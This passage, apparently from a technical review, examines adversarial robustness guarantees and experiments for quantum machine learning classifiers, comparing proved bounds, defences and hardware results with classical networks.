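All these guarantees need only the outcome probabilities. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* points out that one can estimate these by running a device repeatedly, without knowing how it works inside. Someone with a full description of the circuit, including its noise, can calculate the exact robustness of an input.

For each other class, Guan and colleagues look for the state closest in fidelity to the input that makes that class at least as probable as the original class. Because the circuit and the measurement are linear, this is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. The solution is also an adversarial example that one can add to the training data. For ordinary neural networks, nonlinear layers make the corresponding problem NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently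 in general.

The computation required in the worst case grows as the 6.5th power of the number of amplitudes, so each additional qubit multiplies it by about 90. This makes the calculation infeasible for 784 qubits.

Guan and colleagues also state that the problem becomes NP-hard if the attacker must use a pure state, because it is then one of a family of quadratic programs that are hard in general. But this program has only one constraint besides normalisation, which makes it much easier. By the Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, for any mixed state and any two observables, some pure state gives the same two average values. Since an encoded image is a pure state, the best pure-state attack on it is therefore exactly as close in fidelity to the original as the best attack of any kind.

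If an attacker can change only the image, finding the smallest pixel change is again a nonlinear problem, because the states that encode images do not form a convex set. A mixture of two such states is usually not an encoded image. The semidefinite program still gives a valid lower bound on robustness, but the actual robustness may be much higher.

### Lipschitz bounds for trainable encodings

Some circuits have an encoding that changes during training. *Training robust and generalizable quantum models* (2023) derives a Lipschitz bound for them, which Berberich, Fellner and Holm (2025), in *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning*, apply to time series. Each gate in these circuits rotates the state by an angle w·x + θ, where x is the input and the weights w and the offset θ are trainable. The output is the average value of a measurement, and it cannot change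 faster than

L = 2 · ‖M‖ · the sum over all gates of ‖w‖ · ‖H‖,

where ‖M‖ is the largest absolute value the measurement can return and ‖H‖ is the strength of the gate's rotation. If the sign of the output determines the label, no input change shorter than the absolute output divided by L can flip it.

This formula covers circuits that load the input several times, which the calculation for product encoding does not, but it can greatly underestimate robustness. Product encoding of 784 pixels uses one gate per pixel, each with a weight of π/2, so L is 784π, while the direct calculation gave a maximum rate of π. For an output of 0.2, the direct calculation guarantees robustness to pixel perturbations of length up to 0.064, and the formula only up to 0.00008. The formula gives a smaller value because it allows for a perturbation that affects every gate at full strength, whereas each of these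 gates responds to only one pixel.

Berberich and colleagues train circuits with a penalty on the squared weights, which lowers L. They point out that training cannot lower L when the encoding is fixed, because it changes only the offsets, and L does not depend on them. Training can still increase the guaranteed distance of a fixed-encoding circuit by increasing its margin, since the distance depends on both the margin and L. With a trainable encoding, the penalty increases the guaranteed distance only if L falls by a larger factor than the margin. In the extreme case where all weights are zero, the output is perfectly robust because it does not depend on the input.

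### Guarantees against restricted attackers

Dowling and colleagues also study attackers who can make large changes but only of certain kinds, such as changing just a few pixels. They argue that under amplitude encoding, changing k of n pixels moves the state by only about k/n, so the margin guarantee covers such attacks.

This understates the movement, because k/n is roughly the loss of fidelity, and the trace norm is about twice the square root of that loss. The difference is large for dark images. Turning just one of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST digit from black to white moves the amplitude-encoded state by about 0.21, which exceeds a margin of 0.2.

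Under product encoding, a change to one pixel can move the state by the maximum distance of 2. For this case, Dowling and colleagues bound the probability that a local attack changes the output by a given amount. The bound depends on scrambling, which is how far the circuit spreads a disturbance from the attacked qubits to the measured ones. If no chain of gates connects the two sets of qubits, the attack has no effect, but the classifier also ignores those pixels. The theorem assumes Haar-random inputs, so it has the same weakness as the exponential upper bounds when applied to images.

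Another result concerns universal attacks, in which a single perturbation flips the answer on every input. If each qubit encodes one or two pixel values, an attacker who changes the image can only rotate each qubit separately. Dowling and colleagues prove that these separate rotations cannot closely approximate a given universal attack if the circuit is sufficiently chaotic, meaning that it turns a simple operation on one qubit into a highly entangled operation on many.

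They also show that some scrambling circuits lack this protection. Circuits built only from Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently, always have a universal attack made of separate rotations. Being far from one universal attack does not prove that an attack will fail, since others may exist. Chaotic circuits may also be hard to train, and if their outputs concentrate around zero, the margin guarantee against small perturbations weakens.

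### Restoring the image before classifying it

Liao and colleagues propose a defence against attackers who can change the quantum state in any way. It adapts the classical idea of replacing each input with the nearest generated image. No efficient way of finding the nearest encoded state is known for an arbitrary quantum state, so they use an approximation:

1. Measure each qubit separately on many copies of the input to estimate its state. This is called single-qubit tomography.
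2. Combine the estimates into a state without entanglement.
3. Find the pixel values whose encoding is closest to that state.
4. Encode these values again and classify the result.

Their Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on the unconstrained robustness of the defended classifier. If the original classifier has an in-distribution robustness of r on an input with n pixels, the proof first shows that the unconstrained robustness is at least

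2 − 2 · (1 − r²/16)^(1/(2n)).

For r = 0.5 and n = 784, this is only about 0.00002. The published theorem has 1/n in place of 1/(2n) when n is even, which doubles the result. The proof of this improvement relies on the false claim that states without entanglement between two equal halves of the system come arbitrarily close to every state. An equal superposition of all zeros and all ones, for example, has a fidelity of at most one half with any state without that entanglement. The improved formula is still correct because an encoded image is a pure state, for which a stronger inequality between fidelity and trace norm gives the same exponent.

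Both values are tiny compared with 0.2, which a margin of 0.2 guarantees without any defence. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound can be several orders of magnitude below the upper bound when n is large.

Much of this weakness comes from the proof. Suppose the defence fits each pixel separately and may return any image. A perturbation with a trace norm of T moves the estimated state of each qubit by at most T, which changes the fitted pixel by at most about T/π. Over n pixels, the image changes by at most about √n · T/π in l2 norm, and its encoded state moves by at most about √n · T. If no encoded image within 0.5 of the original has a different label, the attacker needs a trace norm of at least about 0.5/√784, or 0.018, which is roughly 900 times the guarantee from the proof.

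The defence still requires thousands of copies of each input to estimate the qubits this precisely. It also converts the quantum state back into an ordinary image before classification. An attacker who can change that image faces the same classifier as before, so the defence does not improve robustness against attacks on the pixels.

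## Measured robustness of quantum classifiers

In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the guarantees for individual circuits on a quantum computer. Their attacks came within about 0.003 of a proved lower bound, but this difference doesn't measure the gap between trained classifiers and the best possible classifier.

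### The 20-qubit experiment

The researchers used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit superconducting chip for two binary classification tasks. In the first, the classifier distinguished the letters Q and T. The data were 600 images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each reduced to 15 by 15 pixels. The values of the central 169 pixels set the angles of rotation gates spread throughout the circuit. The trained classifier labelled 96% of the test images correctly.

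The second task used quantum data. A circuit prepared a cluster state, a standard entangled state, and then rotated its qubits by an angle. The classifier had to decide whether the angle was below or above π/2, and it classified every test state correctly. In both tasks, the classifier measured a single qubit and chose the label according to whether the probability of one outcome was above one half.

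The attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, choosing the direction that increases the classifier's loss. On a quantum processor, measuring each pixel's gradient takes two extra circuit evaluations, each requiring many runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the gradients for 20 images and selected the 15% of pixels with the largest average values, which accounted for about 90% of the total. They attacked only these pixels in all later images, which reduced the number of circuit evaluations about sevenfold and left out gradients too small to distinguish from measurement noise. For the cluster states, the attack changed the rotation angles of eight neighbouring qubits.

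The researchers chose ten inputs per task, five from each class, and strengthened the perturbation until the measured probability reached one half. They then calculated the infidelity, which is 1 minus the fidelity between the original and perturbed states, and compared it with the lower bound of Guan and colleagues, ½ · (√p₁ − √p₂)². On average, the infidelity exceeded the bound by 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states.

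Whether a difference of 0.003 is small depends on the bound. For an input classified with probability 0.9, the bound is 0.2, and the difference is 1.5% of the bound. At a probability of 0.6, the bound is 0.010, and the same difference is about 30% of the bound.

### Why the agreement does not close the gap

*Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, which reviews the experiment, defines both the lower bound and the attack distance for one classifier and one input. Liao and colleagues' limit applies to every possible classifier, and the experimenters did not calculate it.

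A very fragile classifier could pass the same test. If it assigned its labels with a probability of 0.51, the lower bound would be about 0.0001. An attack might match that value almost exactly, even if another classifier could be thousands of times as robust.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the infidelity on the output qubit, after the circuit had processed the input. A fixed circuit can't make two states easier to distinguish, so the input states differ by at least as much as the outputs and possibly by much more. Suppose an attacker rotates eight neighbouring qubits of an ideal cluster state by π/8 each, the distance from the edge of either class to the dividing angle. The infidelity between the original and altered input states is then about 0.27, however little the output qubit changes.

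The agreement at the output is also partly automatic. If the output qubit is a random mixture of 0 and 1, the infidelity between its original state and an even mixture exactly equals the lower bound whichever perturbation caused the change, so an inefficient attack would match the bound as well as an efficient one. A real output qubit may also contain superposition, so the match need not be exact. The experiment supports using the formula on noisy hardware, but it is weak evidence that the attack found the smallest change to the input.

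The exact robustness at the input would settle this, but the semidefinite program that calculates it could take about 10³⁹ steps for 20 qubits.

In *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, adversarial training raised the average lower bound on robustness for the least robust fifth of the inputs by a factor of 4.22 for the letters and 4.74 for the cluster states. Accuracy on unperturbed letters fell to 88%, while accuracy on the cluster states stayed at 100%.

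### Noise and weak gradients

Zhang and colleagues also compared their letter classifier with a small classical network of similar size and accuracy, which received 9 by 9 pixel versions of the images. They measured sensitivity S as the change in ln(p/(1 − p)) per unit of perturbation, where p is the predicted probability. They then averaged 1/(1 + e^S) over 200 inputs to get a robustness score. A network that does not respond to the attack scores 0.5, and a very sensitive one scores close to zero.

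The quantum classifier scored 0.0089, more than 64 times the classical network's score. This ratio exaggerates the difference in sensitivity, because the score falls almost exponentially as sensitivity rises. If all inputs were equally sensitive, the scores would correspond to sensitivities of about 4.7 for the quantum classifier and 8.9 for the classical network, making the classical network about twice as sensitive.

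The researchers attribute the advantage to noise in the processor. In their model, noise multiplies the difference z between the two outcome probabilities by a factor u below 1. If z is 0.8 and u is 0.5, sensitivity to small perturbations falls to about a fifth of its original value, which improves the score.

But this kind of noise does not change the smallest perturbation that flips the label, so it does not make the classifier more robust in the sense used to measure the classical gap.

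Noise can still make the perturbation harder to find. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, and shrinking all gradients equally leaves the signs unchanged. On hardware, however, an attacker has to estimate the gradients from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 runs per circuit evaluation, the error in a gradient is typically about 0.02. The attacker would almost always get the sign of a gradient of 0.1 right, but if noise reduced that gradient to 0.01, the estimated sign would be right only about two thirds of the time.

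Such weak gradients can hide vulnerability without removing it. An attacker could use more runs, simulate the circuit without noise to find the right direction, or try an attack that needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues call the effect gradient masking. They point out that noise makes the circuit less responsive to every change in the input, including those needed for classification, and they do not claim that quantum algorithms are inherently more robust.

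They also compared three-qubit circuits with classical networks in a noiseless simulation, at ten matched sizes from about 160 to 1,600 parameters. The quantum scores ranged from 0.040 to 0.105 and the classical scores from 0.062 to 0.103. The quantum circuit scored higher at five sizes and lower at the other five, so the simulation shows no consistent quantum advantage.

This result does not establish that noise caused the advantage on hardware. The hardware score of about 0.33 used for comparison with the simulated scores comes from the adversarially trained classifier. With ordinary training, the hardware classifier scored 0.0089, which is below every score in the simulation. The smallest classical network in the simulation scored 0.075, but a network with the same number of parameters scored at most 0.00014 in the hardware comparison. The two sets of scores therefore do not seem comparable.

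### Quantum and classical networks without noise

Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that quantum models were usually more vulnerable to gradient attacks than a classical network. They simulated nine-qubit circuits followed by a classical output layer and tested them on MNIST and AZ-Class, a data set with 23 classes of Android malware.

The researchers first compressed the data because nine qubits cannot hold all the input values under the encodings they used. They reduced each input to nine values for angle encoding, which sets one qubit's rotation per value, and to 512 for amplitude encoding. The classical network received the uncompressed data.

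The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept under projected gradient descent (PGD) with l-infinity perturbations of up to ε. PGD is the step-by-step attack that adversarial training also uses. Most values are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Data and network | Accuracy without attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
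| MNIST, classical | 96.6% | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, angle encoding, 2 layers | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 92.6% | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Malware, classical | 95.9% | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Malware, angle encoding, 2 layers | 49.8% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Malware, amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 67.0% | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the smallest perturbation, the classical network lost almost no accuracy, while every quantum model in the table lost more than half of its accuracy. On the malware data, the shallow angle-encoded circuit did better than the classical network at the two larger perturbations, but its accuracy at ε = 0.10 was only about 15%, compared with about 10% for the classical network.

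The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quantum circuit, because the networks differed in accuracy and in the data they received. The same ε may also allow perturbations of different overall size. If the attack changes the values after compression, a change of 0.01 to each of nine values has an l2 norm of 0.03, while the same change to each of 784 pixels has an l2 norm of 0.28.

Under the same assumption, the smallest attack can change the circuit's output only slightly. Changing nine rotation angles by 0.01 each moves the state by at most 0.09 in trace norm each time the circuit loads the data, or 0.18 for two layers. Each measured value, on a scale from −1 to 1, can therefore change by at most 0.18. The classical output layer may magnify these changes, so it could cause much of the measured vulnerability.

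Nowmi and colleagues ran these attacks only on noiseless circuits, so their results do not contradict the claim that noise weakens gradients. They also found that a 1% depolarising error on each gate reduced the 50-layer amplitude-encoded circuit's accuracy on unperturbed MNIST images from 92.6% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing.

### Attacks borrowed from a classical network

Some evidence for a quantum advantage in robustness comes from attacks designed against a different model. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (Nakhl, West and Usman, 2026) reviews tests on 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Researchers used PGD to perturb images until they fooled a classical convolutional network, then gave the same images to quantum classifiers. The classical network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the quantum classifiers' fell much less.

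The comparison is unequal because the attack used the classical network's gradients but not those of the quantum classifiers. A fair test would also attack each quantum classifier directly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by West and colleagues that suggested a quantum advantage. That benchmark also transferred attacks from classical models, so the same reservation applies.

Nakhl and colleagues mainly study a more efficient way to load images. Preparing an exact amplitude-encoded state usually takes a very deep circuit. Their method breaks the state down into a chain of small matrices and builds a shallower circuit that prepares it approximately. They aimed for a fidelity of at least 60% with the exact state, and for Fashion-MNIST the most common fidelity was about 83%. Classifiers trained and tested on these approximate states did better against the transferred attacks than those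 using exact states.

At 83% fidelity, the approximate state is 0.82 from the exact one in trace norm, and at 60% it is 1.26 away. Under amplitude encoding, an adversarial perturbation with a tenth of the image's length moves the state by only about 0.20. The classifiers therefore tolerated much larger changes than such a perturbation would make, but those changes were not chosen to cause errors. Classical networks also tolerate large random perturbations, yet they fail under small adversarial ones.

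The approximation might blur out a perturbation that relies on exact pixel values. But it is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the method could include it in the attack. Nakhl and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold against such an attacker or one with a quantum computer.

The paper also reports a small hardware test with two classes of 8 by 8 pixel images, which fit into five qubits. With exact state preparation, accuracy was 45.8%, about the level of guessing. The approximate method's shorter circuit made the classifier usable on this device, with an accuracy of 95%, which fell to 66.8% under adversarial perturbations.

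### Retraining the classical control

Testing whether a quantum component improves robustness requires a classical network that matches the rest of the model. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to hybrid networks, which combine classical and quantum parts. It separates three possible sources of an apparent advantage: quantum processing, weak attacks, and classical changes introduced with the quantum component.

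Their first hybrid adds a small simulated quantum circuit to a ResNet-18. The circuit takes the ResNet's class scores as input, and the model combines the circuit's output with the ResNet's prediction. The hybrid also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every image. The researchers tested it on MNIST, 28 by 28 pixel scans of abdominal organs and CIFAR-10, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 32, 8 and 2 brightness steps out of 255, respectively.

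The hybrid was harder to fool than the plain ResNet-18 in 94 of 96 comparisons under standard attacks. But Azimi and colleagues prove that ordinary probability calculations can reproduce everything the circuit measures. They also show that a random transformation before the circuit, redrawn for every prediction, removes almost all information about the image, so the quantum part supplies random numbers that hardly depend on the input.

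They then designed attacks that take this randomness into account. When each image was scored by its worst result over 30 attacks, the hybrid's robust accuracy was higher by an average of 2.7 percentage points on MNIST, 3.6 on the organ scans and 7.2 on CIFAR-10.

The researchers trained each main type of model five times to find the source of this remaining advantage. One control was a ResNet-18 with the same image noise but no quantum circuit. The table shows the average gain in robust accuracy over the plain ResNet-18.

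| Data | Hybrid | ResNet-18 with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Organ scans | 4.2 points | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 points | 4.6 points |

The differences between the two columns are within the statistical uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, where the effect is clearest, the image noise accounts for nearly all of the gain. Separate training runs of the same model varied with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, so comparing single runs could easily have been misleading. Adversarial training had a much larger effect, with robust accuracies 38 to 87 points above the hybrid's.

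The second model avoids the two weaknesses of the first. Its six-qubit circuit receives information about the image and is outside the class of circuits that the proof covers. Azimi and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps. Robust accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 44.9% without the circuit and 45.5% with a classical replacement. When the circuit was switched off after training, robust accuracy was 45.9%, because the network had learned to barely use it.

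These models are mostly classical, so the results don't rule out an advantage for classifiers that do all their processing in a quantum circuit. But a similar control would help interpret the 20-qubit experiment. One could pull the classical network's output probabilities towards one half by the same factor as the processor's noise does. This would improve the network's robustness score without changing its decision boundary.

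### The missing experiment

Liao and colleagues give a limit on robustness for encoded images but leave open how far below it trained quantum classifiers fall. Azimi and colleagues cite the limit's slow decline with system size, but none of the four experimental studies calculates the limit for a trained classifier.

An ordinary computer could run such a test with amplitude encoding, because the ten qubits needed for an MNIST digit are easy to simulate. The experiment could proceed as follows:

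1. Train one generator on two classes of MNIST digits, and scale every generated image to the same length, because amplitude encoding ignores overall brightness.
2. Train a quantum classifier and a classical network to equal accuracy on these images, and repeat the training several times.
3. Calculate the latent-space limit from the share of images that each classifier assigns to each class.
4. Estimate how far the generator's output can move for a given latent step, both in pixel l2 distance and in trace norm. If c is the inner product of two scaled images, their encoded states are 2 · √(1 − c²) apart.
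5. Measure the latent-space, in-distribution and unconstrained pixel robustness of both classifiers with the same attacks, including one that uses no gradients.
6. Measure the quantum classifier's robustness to changes in the state itself, in trace norm.

The last step does not require an attack if the circuit measures only one qubit, because the trace norm of the smallest successful perturbation then equals the margin. The other measurements would allow the same three-factor split as in the classical case, and would show whether a quantum classifier has less decision boundary in latent space than a classical network, or is better protected against images that the generator cannot produce.

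The upper bound is not very informative when the classes are far apart, so the choice of data matters. In the 20-qubit experiment, the angles of the two classes of cluster states differ by at least π/4. If the same angle applies to all 20 qubits, ideal states from different classes are at least 1.96 apart in trace norm, out of a maximum of 2. A classifier that separates the classes correctly therefore has an in-distribution robustness of at least 1.96 on every input, and no valid upper bound on that robustness can be below 1.96.

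Product encoding would be harder to test because it needs one qubit per pixel. Even a 5 by 5 pixel image needs 25 qubits, and simulating a general circuit of that size involves about 34 million amplitudes. But the distance between two product-encoded images depends only on their pixel values, so researchers could estimate the limit for all 784 pixels without simulating a circuit. If the estimate were close to 2, they would know before training any classifier that the limit barely restricts robustness.
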